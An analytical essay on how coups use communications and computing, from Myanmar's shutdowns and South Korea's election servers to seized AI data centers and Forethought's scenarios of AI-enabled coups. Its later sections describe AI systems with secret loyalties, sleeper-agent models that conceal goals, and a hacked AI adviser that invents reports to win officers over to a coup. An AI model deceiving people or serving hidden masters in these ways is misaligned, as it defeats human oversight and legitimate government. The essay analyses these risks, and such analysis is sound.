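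Most of the internet came back within hours of the wires being cut. After that the army mainly gave orders to companies. It had them block Facebook, then other sites, and secretly sent them lists of activists' and lawyers' phone numbers to cut off. A few days after the coup the communications ministry told every mobile operator to shut down its data network. *Myanmar*, a human rights statement on the shutdown, reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks found connectivity had fallen to 16 percent of its usual level by that afternoon. Telenor, a Norwegian company with 18 million customers in the country, said it had complied because of local law and to protect its employees.

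The raids probably made these orders easier to enforce. An industry source told Reuters that companies obeyed because otherwise soldiers "can just come in with guns and cut the wires". Telenor and another foreign operator, Ooredoo, also risked losing their licenses if they protested. The army soon put officers from its Signal Corps in charge of the government's telecommunications department.

Myanmar is also a rare example of an army using a network to collect information. Months before the coup, officials had ordered telecom companies to install equipment that could intercept calls, messages and web traffic and track people's locations without the companies' help. The officials presented this as a request from the civilian government, but one executive said the companies knew the army would control the equipment. Reuters could not establish how many companies had fully installed it. Two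 sources said the army was intercepting some calls after the coup. This capability depended on technicians' earlier work, not on the soldiers with wire cutters.

Shutting down the internet was expensive for the new rulers too. International bank transactions stopped, and the army has large business interests. When the army began to allow more services in late April, it started with local banks' apps. Enormous protests took place despite the cuts. Many people got around the blocks with virtual private networks, which disguise the sites a user visits, or with foreign SIM cards.

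### Sudan and the use of shutdown orders

Sudan's coup later that year relied more on orders to companies. On 25 October 2021, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan dissolved the joint military-civilian government, and troops detained the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok. Soldiers entered the state broadcaster's headquarters in Omdurman. Mobile internet went down nationwide the same morning, after the authorities ordered operators to cut it.

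The operators then faced conflicting orders. In November a court in Khartoum told them to restore service, but the telecommunications regulator said that the state of emergency justified keeping it off. A judge then ordered the arrest of the companies' chief executives until their customers were back online. Service returned on 18 November, more than three weeks after the coup. The shutdown made organizing harder and kept many videos of the violence from getting out, but protest organizers still brought out huge crowds on 30 October by using leaflets and neighborhood committees.

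Plotters don't always want the internet off. In Gabon in August 2023, President Ali Bongo's government cut it on the day of a disputed election. Officers overthrew Bongo four days later, and service came back within hours. Many people in the capital were celebrating. Plotters who expect such a welcome have good reason to let the public and the army see it.

### Election computers in Seoul and Bissau

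Two recent cases involved government computers directly. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. He was trying to paralyze the legislature, so this was an attempted executive coup.

Yoon's government sent 280 soldiers to parliament and 297 to the National Election Commission, according to Asia Business Daily's *297 Martial Law Troops 'Seize Election Commission'*. About ten of them entered the commission's building within six minutes of the martial law declaration and took the phones of the five employees on night duty. Another hundred guarded the lobby, and the troops stayed for three hours and 20 minutes. The Korea Times (2024) reported that some of them inspected the server room. Security footage in Asia Business Daily's *Opposition Lawmakers on National Assembly's Public Administration Committee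 Analyze CCTV* shows them photographing the servers.

The defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, said the troops were there to assess whether to investigate election fraud, which Yoon had long suspected. The intelligence service had checked the commission's servers in 2023 and found security weaknesses, but a former official of the service testified that it had made no findings of fraud, according to a Reuters report by Park. An opposition lawmaker suggested that the troops had meant to steal the voter list. Under either explanation, the aim was to get information from the computers rather than just switch them off. That information could have helped Yoon justify martial law afterward, but it could not have stopped parliament from voting that night.

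The troops ran out of time. GIGA, a German research institute, points to a delay in mobilizing the soldiers sent to parliament, which gave lawmakers time to enter and vote down martial law. In a more traditional move, the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, relayed presidential orders to cut off electricity and water to critical news organizations. A court later sentenced him to seven years in prison (JURIST, *South Korea court sentences former minister to prison*). In February 2026, a court sentenced Yoon to life for leading an insurrection (Connor 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*).

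In Guinea-Bissau, armed men destroyed election data. On 26 November 2025, a day before the presidential election results were due, officers announced that they had deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and halted the electoral process. The election commission said the following week that raiders had taken its staff's computers and the tally sheets from the regions, and wrecked the server that stored the results. It could not finish the count. The raid needed no technical skill, and it removed the evidence of who had won. Some of Embaló's opponents suspected him of staging the coup to avoid defeat, which would make it closer to an executive coup.

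### Do plotters still go first to state television?

Plotters in the coup attempts of 2025 and 2026 still wanted the state broadcaster, but they generally made another move first. In Madagascar, an army unit called CAPSAT joined street protests on 11 October 2025. Three days later, after President Andry Rajoelina had fled, the unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced on national radio that the military had taken power. In Guinea-Bissau, gunfire broke out near the presidential palace before officers appeared on state television. In Benin, soldiers attacked the president's residence on 7 December and then announced on television that they had removed him.

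In Niger in August 2026, the rebels began by taking officers hostage at the air base. The state channel, Télé Sahel, went off the air for just over an hour the next morning, according to *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026). It is unclear whether rebels or loyal troops interrupted it. Once it was back, the defense minister used it to denounce the rebels (AP, 2026).

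In Madagascar, Rajoelina planned to address the nation on state television on 13 October, but had to delay the speech when soldiers threatened to take over the broadcaster. He spoke on Facebook instead. Like Erdoğan in Turkey, he got his message out without the state channel, but he had lost the support of the army and much of the public, and he was out of power the next day. Benin's plotters got their announcement on the air but still lost within a day, after loyal troops resisted and Nigeria sent jets to help drive them out of the television station and a military camp.

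Four attempts are too few to measure how much a broadcaster helps plotters. The big coup data sets don't help much either, because Powell and Thyne recorded the date and outcome of each attempt but not which buildings the plotters occupied, and the Cline Center's categories also leave this out. A researcher would have to review hundreds of coups and record when plotters took a station, how long they kept it and whether they managed to broadcast.

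Even then, the result would be hard to interpret. Suppose that plotters who captured the main station succeeded 70 percent of the time and the rest only 30 percent. The broadcast might have won over undecided officers, as Singh's theory predicts, or the plotters might have reached the station because the army already supported them, as Rabinowitz suspects. The best evidence would come from comparing similarly strong attempts in which chance, such as a broken transmitter, decided whether the plotters got on the air.

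### Was DOGE a coup carried out through software?

In early 2025 several American writers argued that a coup could now take place without soldiers or broadcasts. They were writing about the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which President Donald Trump created by executive order on his first day back in office. The businessman Elon Musk was its public leader. Trump ordered federal agencies to give DOGE's staff full and prompt access to the agencies' unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

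Within two weeks, DOGE staff had access to Treasury systems that handle more than $5 trillion of federal payments a year. A senior Treasury official, David Lebryk, left his post after a dispute over that access. At the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on millions of federal workers, Musk's aides reportedly locked some career officials out of the computer systems. The Treasury said its new staff could only read payment data, but later admitted in court that one of them, Marko Elez, had mistakenly been given the ability to change a payment database for a short time. It said he never used it.

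The historian Timothy Snyder made the best-known version of this argument in his February 2025 essay *Of Course It's a Coup*. He asked readers to imagine armed men storming the same government offices, which everyone would recognize as a coup. In his view, power now lies more in computers than in buildings, so people who take over the computers without any right to them have also carried out a coup. Musk held no elected office. Congress decides how the government spends money, but whoever controls the payment system could in practice overrule it by stopping payments. That concern had some basis, because the Treasury told a court it had set up a process to flag certain foreign aid payments for review before they went out.

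The main objection to calling this a coup is that nobody was trying to remove the chief executive, which Powell and Thyne's definition requires. Trump had won an election and had appointed or approved the people involved, who were carrying out his order. Some of the access may have been illegal, but that alone would not meet the definition.

Snyder's argument works better as a warning about an executive coup carried out through control of computers. The important question is whether the checks on the president still worked. On 8 February, about a week after DOGE staff got into the Treasury systems, a federal judge temporarily blocked their access. Other judges limited access at other agencies, and the administration appealed. In June the Supreme Court allowed DOGE staff to see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. Musk left the government at the end of May, and by November the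 head of the personnel office said DOGE no longer existed as a central organization.

On this record, "coup" is the wrong word for the DOGE episode, because judges could still restrict what the president's appointees did and the administration fought those restrictions in court. But a week's delay is long when someone with administrator access could copy a database or stop a payment in minutes.

The DOGE dispute also helps explain why soldiers have mostly cut systems off instead of using them. DOGE's staff could work inside the Treasury's systems because officials gave them accounts, under an order that most of the civil service accepted as coming from the president. The soldiers at Türk Telekom took hostages but could not turn the systems off. Myanmar's army got its interception equipment through a ministry months before the coup, while the soldiers it sent to cut wires caused an outage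 of a few hours. To use a system, plotters needed its operators to cooperate, which was much easier to achieve with an official order than by storming the building.

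## What would plotters hold after occupying an AI data center?

Soldiers who occupied an AI data center would control its doors and switches within minutes, but they could not make the computers do anything new. Only people with the right accounts can do that, and they usually work somewhere else. A new ruler could hire engineers or reach a deal with the owner given months, but a coup leaves much less time. The troops at South Korea's election commission stayed for three hours and 20 minutes, and Benin's plotters lost within a day.

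### Who controls each part of the site

| Layer | Who normally controls it | What soldiers on the premises gain |
|---|---|---|
| Building | The owner or landlord, through guards | Almost complete control |
| Power and cooling | A utility outside, technicians inside | The ability to stop them; running them takes technicians |
| Chips | The operator | Possession, but no way to give them work |
| Stored weights | The model's developer | Files they may be unable to read |
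| Administrator access | The operator's engineers, often in another city | Nothing, unless someone with an account helps |
| Staff | Their employer | Captives who know part of the system |
| Network links | Telecom companies and the operator's network engineers | The ability to cut them, but not to direct the traffic |

Several companies often rent space in the same data center, so the computers that soldiers want may fill only part of the building. An article in Lawfare suggested that regulators set standards for who may enter buildings that house sensitive AI projects, how companies screen their staff, and what hardware they let in. Such rules would make it harder for a spy to get in, but they would not delay infantry for long.

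Data centers usually get their electricity from the local grid, so the government could tell the utility to cut off a captured site. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, however, data centers typically have industrial-scale generators and backup batteries for blackouts. The machines might therefore keep running until the fuel ran out. The occupiers would need technicians to keep the generators and cooling running, but they could shut both down without help.

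Plotters would hold chips worth a lot of money. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that a standard GPU such as Nvidia's H100 is portable enough to smuggle, while a chip made by Cerebras is much harder to steal. But even if plotters stole chips, the coup would be over before they found a buyer.

### Encryption, distant administrators and remote cut-off

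Stored weights seem the easiest thing to carry away, since even a trillion-weight model fits on one storage drive, but plotters may be unable to use them. Companies can encrypt stored files, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read them. If the company keeps its keys in a separate system at another site, a soldier who takes the drive has only scrambled data.

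A server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. When it starts up, it identifies itself to the system that holds the keys, requests one, and loads the decrypted weights into its chips' memory. Encrypting the stored files does not protect this working copy, so a model that was running when the soldiers arrived might go on running. If the power goes off, the working copy is lost and the server needs the key again, which the company can refuse to send. A power cut could therefore end the plotters' chance of using the model, whichever side caused it. Some newer chips also keep data encrypted while they are working on it, a technique called confidential computing.

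The occupiers would also need administrator accounts to control the machines, and seizing the building doesn't give them those accounts. A large operator usually manages the accounts for all its sites together, so its engineers elsewhere can close a captured technician's account or replace the passwords for the whole occupied site.

Remote cut-off means ending a site's service, software or access from somewhere else. An operator can do it by closing accounts, withholding keys, and sending customers' requests to other sites. Most of these measures depend on the network links, which the soldiers can cut. Cutting the links would stop the operator's engineers from reaching the machines, but it would also disconnect the ministries, phones and cameras that might have used the AI. An isolated site could still answer requests from inside the building if someone there had a working account and the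 login system did not depend on computers elsewhere.

Not every site has all these safeguards. A small government data center might keep its keys, administrators and only backup in the same building, where soldiers who arrived during working hours would find almost every layer. Large commercial operators are much less likely to do this, because they run many sites and have to plan for fires and thefts.

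### Forcing the staff to help

Soldiers can get some of what they lack by threatening staff. In Myanmar, they forced technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, while in Turkey the staff at Türksat are said to have stalled for an hour. Both groups of soldiers wanted something turned off, which is fairly easy to check. It would be harder to check the work of an engineer ordered to have an AI model search phone records for officers loyal to the government. The results might be wrong, or the engineer might have warned a colleague while typing.

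Coercion is also limited by what the captive is able to do. A technician who replaces failed parts can't hand over permissions he doesn't have. An administrator has more to give, but a company can require a second person to approve sensitive changes, and colleagues can close the administrator's account once they know soldiers are holding him. The plotters would have to get what they wanted before anyone noticed the armed raid, which would probably be difficult.

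Coercion would work best against a state agency or a local company, because the engineers and managers with the highest permissions would live in the country. A foreign company's senior engineers may be out of reach, but plotters could still pressure the company by threatening its local staff. Telenor obeyed the Myanmar army's shutdown order partly to protect its employees there. An operator able to cut off a captured site in minutes might well hesitate while soldiers were holding its technicians.

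### Could plotters use the AI?

Plotters could try to use a site's AI themselves, deny it to the government, or offer to return it in exchange for concessions. Using it is the most ambitious aim and probably the least helpful during the coup. Training a large new model takes weeks or months, so only running an existing model could help in time. Plotters might want a model to sort intercepted messages or write announcements. But running one copy of a model takes only a few servers, and developers have released some capable models for anyone to download. Plotters who wanted this kind of help would not need a data center built to serve millions of people.

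A captured data center would be more useful if it held something unavailable elsewhere, such as the government's own records or a live connection to police cameras. Plotters would need working accounts and network links to use either, and those who already had that access would not need to seize the site.

### Denying the AI to the government

As with a telegraph office, soldiers could take a data center out of service without knowing how to run it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the structures and interrupted the power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. The Modern War Institute reports that banks and payment platforms lost digital services. These were wartime attacks by a foreign state,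 but they show that an attacker can disrupt many organizations at once without operating the servers.

How much service a government would lose depends on how much computing capacity it has left. Suppose it needs 60 units of capacity and has five sites with 20 units each. If plotters take one or two sites, at least 60 units remain, and the government can maintain full service, provided that its work can move to the other sites. If they take three, only 40 units remain, and the government has to cut its service by a third.

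Now suppose that one site has 80 of the 100 units and the others share the rest. If plotters take the big site, the government has 20 units to meet a need of 60, so it loses two-thirds of its service. In general, if the government needs *D* units and has *R* left, it loses a share of 1 − *R*/*D* whenever *R* is smaller than *D*. The basic reason for splitting capacity among sites is that, although both countries have the same total capacity, plotters must hold three buildings in the first to do half the damage they could do with one in the second.

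Work can move to other sites only if the government's models and data are already there and enough capacity is free. Suppose the government needs 60 of the 100 units and private customers use another 30. If plotters take one of the five equal sites, 80 units remain for a combined need of 90. If the operator serves its private customers first, the government gets only 50 units and loses a sixth of its service. If the government has priority, it keeps all 60 and private customers get 20. The real margins could be thin, since large AI sites already use most of their power capacity.

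The sites also have to be able to work without one another. On 20 October 2025 a software fault at Amazon Web Services in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations, though the buildings were undamaged. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) treats the outage as a warning about how much now depends on the physical equipment behind the cloud, but the outage is better evidence of the danger of relying on shared software. Five sites that all rely on one login system or database could fail together, and soldiers might never occupy the building where that system runs.

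On the other hand, losing a third of its computing would not make a government a third less able to resist a coup, because officials could suspend less urgent work, such as processing tax returns, and give the remaining capacity to the army and the police. If their urgent work needed only 15 units, even the country with one dominant site would have enough left, as long as that work could run on the smaller sites. The government might also disconnect the captured site to stop the plotters from using it.

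### Bargaining with a captured site

Plotters could also hold the site hostage, threatening the government with a long outage or the owner with the loss of its property. The owner of a campus like OpenAI's in Abilene could lose tens of billions of dollars.

Plotters who expect to govern would have reason not to carry out a threat to destroy the data center, because they hope to inherit it. The threat is more believable from plotters who think they are losing, and by then they may want little more than safe passage out of the country. Spare capacity elsewhere also weakens the threat against the government, which can move its work and wait. The owner would still be under pressure, because it would lose the buildings and chips even if its customers' work moved elsewhere.

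Bargaining becomes more promising once a coup has succeeded. In Libya, Gaddafi's government negotiated with foreign oil companies after it took over the state, and a new ruler could deal similarly with a data center's owner. Brookings warns that host countries could gain leverage over the United States if much of the American AI industry came to depend on sites abroad, because those sites would be costly to move. Plotters who captured the state would inherit that leverage without having to post soldiers at the data center.

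### When suppliers have cut customers off

No supplier is known to have cut off an AI data center during a coup. But companies have withdrawn digital services from governments and businesses several times since the start of 2025, usually because of sanctions or political pressure.

In February 2025, the Trump administration sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. That May, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft acknowledged that he had been disconnected but said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. If that is true, an operator could similarly cut off a captured administrator without cutting off the rest of the organization.

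Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost more. The European Union sanctioned it in July 2025, and within days Microsoft cut off its email and other services. Nayara complained that it had paid for its licenses and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month. Nayara physically controlled its refinery and offices throughout, but its employees still could not use their email for about a week.

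A customer that has warning can move its data out before losing access. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services in late September. By then, according to the newspaper, the unit had moved the recordings out.

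Ukraine has lost access to foreign technology in one cut-off and benefited from another. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes how heavily the country relies on foreign technology companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and SpaceX. In March 2025 the American government suspended Ukraine's access to a platform that supplied commercial satellite images, and restored it several days later. In February 2026 SpaceX limited its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine to registered terminals, and the smuggled terminals that Russian units had been using stopped connecting. This is the closest of these cases to a captured data center, because the Russian soldiers still had the equipment.

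In all these cases the supplier could act quickly once it had decided to, but the decision often took longer. Microsoft waited seven weeks after the first report about Unit 8200, far longer than a coup usually takes to succeed or fail. An armed raid would give an operator a much clearer reason to act than a newspaper article would, and its security engineers might act without waiting for legal approval. But an operator worried about hostages, or unsure which side would win, could decide to do nothing for a day or two.

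### A foreign owner's power over a seized site

Many governments would have to leave that decision to a foreign company. The United States dominates the construction of new computing capacity, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, and its biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on it in 2026. When a government's work runs in another country, soldiers at home can't occupy the data center. They can occupy a foreign-owned data center at home, but the owner's engineers can still control it from abroad.

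The owner would then have to decide whose instructions to follow. Soldiers might hold the building and announce that they are the government, while the elected ministers are in hiding but still have their accounts. The owner could keep serving the ministers from other sites or suspend everyone until the situation became clearer. Suspending everyone would do more harm to the side that needed the service more, probably the elected government.

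The company would not be free to choose. Brookings points out that a host country's laws may allow its government to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. New rulers could claim those powers as soon as they controlled the ministries, and could threaten the company's license and staff. The company's home government might forbid it to deal with them. In 2021, Sudan's telephone companies faced conflicting orders from a Sudanese court and a Sudanese regulator. A foreign cloud company could receive conflicting orders from two countries, each able to punish it.

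Foreign ownership therefore makes it harder for plotters to use a captured site, but it doesn't guarantee that the legitimate government can keep using it. In both the Nayara and satellite image cases, a customer lost service because of a political decision made abroad. A president on poor terms with the company's home government could lose access as easily as the plotters could.

### Can the chips report their location or switch off?

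The chipmaker might also have some control over a captured site. Members of the US Congress want advanced chips to have location verification to prevent smuggling to China, and some commentators have proposed kill switches that could disable a chip remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that its GPUs contain any such control and argues that hackers would exploit one. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia is vouching for its own products, but the cases above give no sign that any supplier has disabled chips this way.

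Nvidia has a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which its December 2025 announcement described as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. A small program on each server sends data about the chips to an outside service run by Nvidia. Nvidia says in a technical description that the program is read-only, so it can report on a machine but not change its settings. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also check for tampering. The chip signs a set of measurements with a certificate stored inside it, and Nvidia's service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

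According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the tool could also indicate which country a chip is in by measuring how long signals take to travel. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has spent at most five milliseconds going each way, so the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A slow response proves much less, since the network may have been busy.

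On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. It will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reported that the announcement came a day before the company's chief executive was due to face Congress and marked a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The tool covers a little over 100,000 GPUs so far, a small number worldwide given that IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips.

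American law may soon require some kind of check on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, called for location verification but not kill switches, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for these chips. Periodic site inspections would satisfy that requirement. An amendment by Representative Huizenga to the annual defense bill would begin with a study of which mechanisms can reliably show whether a chip has been diverted.

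The industry disagrees about how hard this would be. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip export bills to the defense bill, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

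None of these measures would do much against a coup. Soldiers who occupied a data center would leave the chips where they were, so a location check would show them in the right country. The chips would also pass the tampering check unless someone had altered their built-in software. Nvidia might notice that the servers had stopped reporting, but the operator would still have to shut the plotters out by closing accounts, withholding keys and redirecting traffic.

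## Could plotters take control of AI without occupying the building?

Soldiers who storm a data center usually lack the accounts they would need to use it. People who already have those accounts, or can give orders to people who do, would not need to storm it. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, regards them as the main danger. In its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. None of their scenarios includes a raid on a data center.

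### Three ways to command AI from inside

Even dictators depend on soldiers to carry out their orders and civil servants to run their ministries, and any of them can refuse. Forethought thinks AI could free a leader from this dependence in three ways, which it calls risk factors.

One possibility is AI that is "singularly loyal" to a leader, which puts his instructions ahead of the law and anyone else's wishes. Suppose an army threatened by a rival power hurries to replace its soldiers with AI-controlled robots. As commander-in-chief, the head of state insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. None of this requires secrecy, and in an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that programming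 robots this way might be completely legal under current American law.

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while following hidden instructions from someone else, most likely an executive at the company that made it. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, the chief executive could have them build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, one of which could eventually run military equipment.

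The last risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else and use it to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading companies, and expects those companies to limit their most dangerous models to a few people. A president with exclusive access could also ask the AI how to get systems loyal only to the president into the army.

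Plotters would not have to control the whole army. Forethought points out that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup, because other forces did not intervene. Davidson thinks it would likewise be enough for 10 percent of an automated army to secretly follow a plotter if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### Which of these capabilities exist?

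The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that companies might be able to run millions or billions of copies of such systems at once by 2030. In April 2025 it said all three risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available, but it considered such AI plausible within five or ten years.

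Hacking is one of the AI abilities that have clearly advanced by late 2026. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, announced in April that its new Mythos model had powerful cybersecurity abilities. Concern about them led to a presidential executive order on AI in June, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

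Davidson described even earlier evidence on persuasion in the AXRP interview, recalling an experiment in which AI wrote posts for a Reddit forum where people invite others to try to change their views. He said from memory that the AI scored near the top percentile of human commenters. The study will probably never appear in a journal, because the forum's rules forbid AI from posing as a person. It also tested persuasion of strangers online, which is very different from persuading a colonel to commit treason.

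Strategic planning is harder to assess. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is correct, but a political maneuver plays out once, over months, among people reacting to one another. Davidson therefore expected AI to improve at strategy later than at coding and mathematics.

No army has replaced its infantry with robots, so scenarios that rely on robot soldiers remain hypothetical. The evidence for secret loyalties still comes mostly from experiments. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it, but in 2025 Forethought judged this kind of deception basic and easy to discover.

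Exclusive access exists in a weak form. In June 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the government approved a broad launch 12 days later. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use this kind of influence to give one party the latest models before an election and withhold them from the other, but it offers no evidence that this has happened. A 12-day head start, when Anthropic and Google have comparable models, is also far smaller than the lead Forethought has in mind.

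Armed forces already buy AI from outside companies. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI services on the US Defense Department's classified systems, and Anthropic had a dispute with the department while negotiating its own contract. An army could plausibly ask a commercial AI system for advice, and one of Forethought's scenarios requires little more than that.

### An AI adviser that does the work of a radio station

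In this scenario, an army still has human soldiers but increasingly relies on AI for strategic advice. Most military personnel use one company's AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. As tensions with a foreign adversary rise, some high-ranking officials, including the few officers cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, become convinced that the civilian government will do irreparable damage to national security.

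These officers hack the adviser and make it tell everyone in the military simultaneously that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters quickly occupy the main government buildings and set up an interim government, and nobody in the military seriously opposes them. Forethought adds that someone who had given the adviser a secret loyalty could do the same thing without hacking it.

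The scenario follows Singh's theory closely, and in the interview Davidson calls Singh's book a good guide to how coups work. He also describes a tactic from the book that doesn't require a transmitter. The plotters call the army's top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has already agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

If Forethought is right, plotters might use a hacked AI adviser in place of a broadcast and no longer need to seize the radio station. They would still need to seize buildings such as the palace, as visible support for their claim to power.

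An officer reads an AI adviser's answer on his own screen, so it works like a radio broadcast only if he knows that nearly every commander has received the same report. The plotters could therefore have the adviser state that all commanders have received it.

Unlike a radio broadcast, a hacked AI adviser could also answer officers' questions. If an officer asked whether a neighboring brigade had joined, it could invent a detailed answer. It could even give different reasons to officers with different politics, though two officers who compared their answers might notice that something was wrong.

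Everything depends on whether officers trust the adviser. Take the officer from the earlier example, who thinks the coup has a 50 percent chance and joins if his estimate rises above 70 percent. Suppose he believes the adviser would report a victory 90 percent of the time if the coup were really winning. Let *q* be the chance, as he sees it, of the same report if the coup were losing, because the system was mistaken or hacked. By Bayes' rule, the report changes his estimate to

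0.9 / (0.9 + *q*).

If he trusts the adviser and puts *q* at 10 percent, his estimate rises to 90 percent and he joins. If he suspects a hack and puts *q* at 60 percent, his estimate rises only to 60 percent and he stays loyal. He joins only if he puts *q* below about 39 percent. A hacked adviser can therefore be very persuasive until officers have good reason to suspect a hack, at which point it becomes nearly useless to the plotters.

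The government could give them that reason. Goebbels's radio announcement discredited the Berlin conspirators' claims in 1944, and Erdoğan reached the Turkish public from a phone. A president who appeared live on television to say that the adviser had been hacked would raise every officer's *q* at once. Forethought's scenario doesn't include such an appearance. To prevent one, the plotters would have to capture the president or take the broadcasters off the air, much as plotters have always had to do.

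### Stopping an AI service by order

People who control a government have another route, which needs no hacking. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, since this was the only way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way around the safeguards on Fable 5.

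A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department had imposed export controls in what the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the first known American use of this kind. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

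Although this was not a coup, it shows how quickly an official letter can stop an AI service, without soldiers having to find a data center or force a technician to help. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said that Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, but it still withdrew the model within hours.

Plotters outside the government could not count on the same result. Anthropic obeyed because the order came from a department with recognized legal authority over it. If officers had seized the Commerce Department that afternoon and sent an identical letter, the company would have had to decide whether they were the government. Such an order would also not affect models that people have already downloaded and run on their own machines.

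Secrecy could make it harder for an AI company's staff to tell whether a sudden order follows the government's rules. The Trump administration has a framework for deciding how the most advanced models reach the public, but it had not published the text by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

### Objections and replies

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why arms manufacturers have never used their fighter planes to seize power. Davidson replied that the planes need pilots, who are trained by the armed forces and committed to the law, and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles if weapons no longer need crews and AI from one or two companies designs most of them. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on two developments that have not yet happened.

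Filan also doubted that a company could trust an AI trained to be secretly loyal to it. An executive who managed to train a model to deceive everyone else would have to wonder whether it was deceiving him too. Even if he were 95 percent sure of its loyalty, he would be risking his already comfortable life on a plan with a 5 percent chance of giving power to the AI instead of him. Davidson answered that the company would have better tests than outsiders, and that companies may release models despite such doubts. But he conceded that a company planning a coup would have to get its AI into the army faster than its rivals did, and that it might hesitate if it feared its own AI.

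Davidson has other doubts about coups led by companies. Someone could test a stored copy of a model years later and discover a hidden loyalty. An automated army would also consist of hundreds of AI systems running different equipment, and making all of them obey one company might be too difficult. A president, by contrast, can demand loyal AI openly and claim a right to it.

Another objection, which Forethought itself raises, is that a leader bent on seizing power would simply remove any safeguards in his way. Forethought replies that the leader would not control some safeguards, such as the conditions in a supplier's contract, and that other powerful people would defend the ones that protect them. It also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would never try without an easy chance.

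The part about contracts looks weaker after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The administration has been fighting in court to label the company a "supply chain risk", which the Center for American Progress treats as punishment for trying to negotiate its contract. Even if a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms, it can penalize the supplier for insisting on them and buy from someone else.

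When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said about 10 percent, but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that there was roughly a 40 percent chance of someone attempting a coup and a 40 percent chance of the attempt working, which multiply to 16 percent. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since either a company or a president might try. These figures are his own judgment and are not based on data.

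### Why the building could still matter

| Route | What plotters need | What they could do | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command from inside | A senior post or administrator access | Change what the AI does | Colleagues who refuse or close their accounts |
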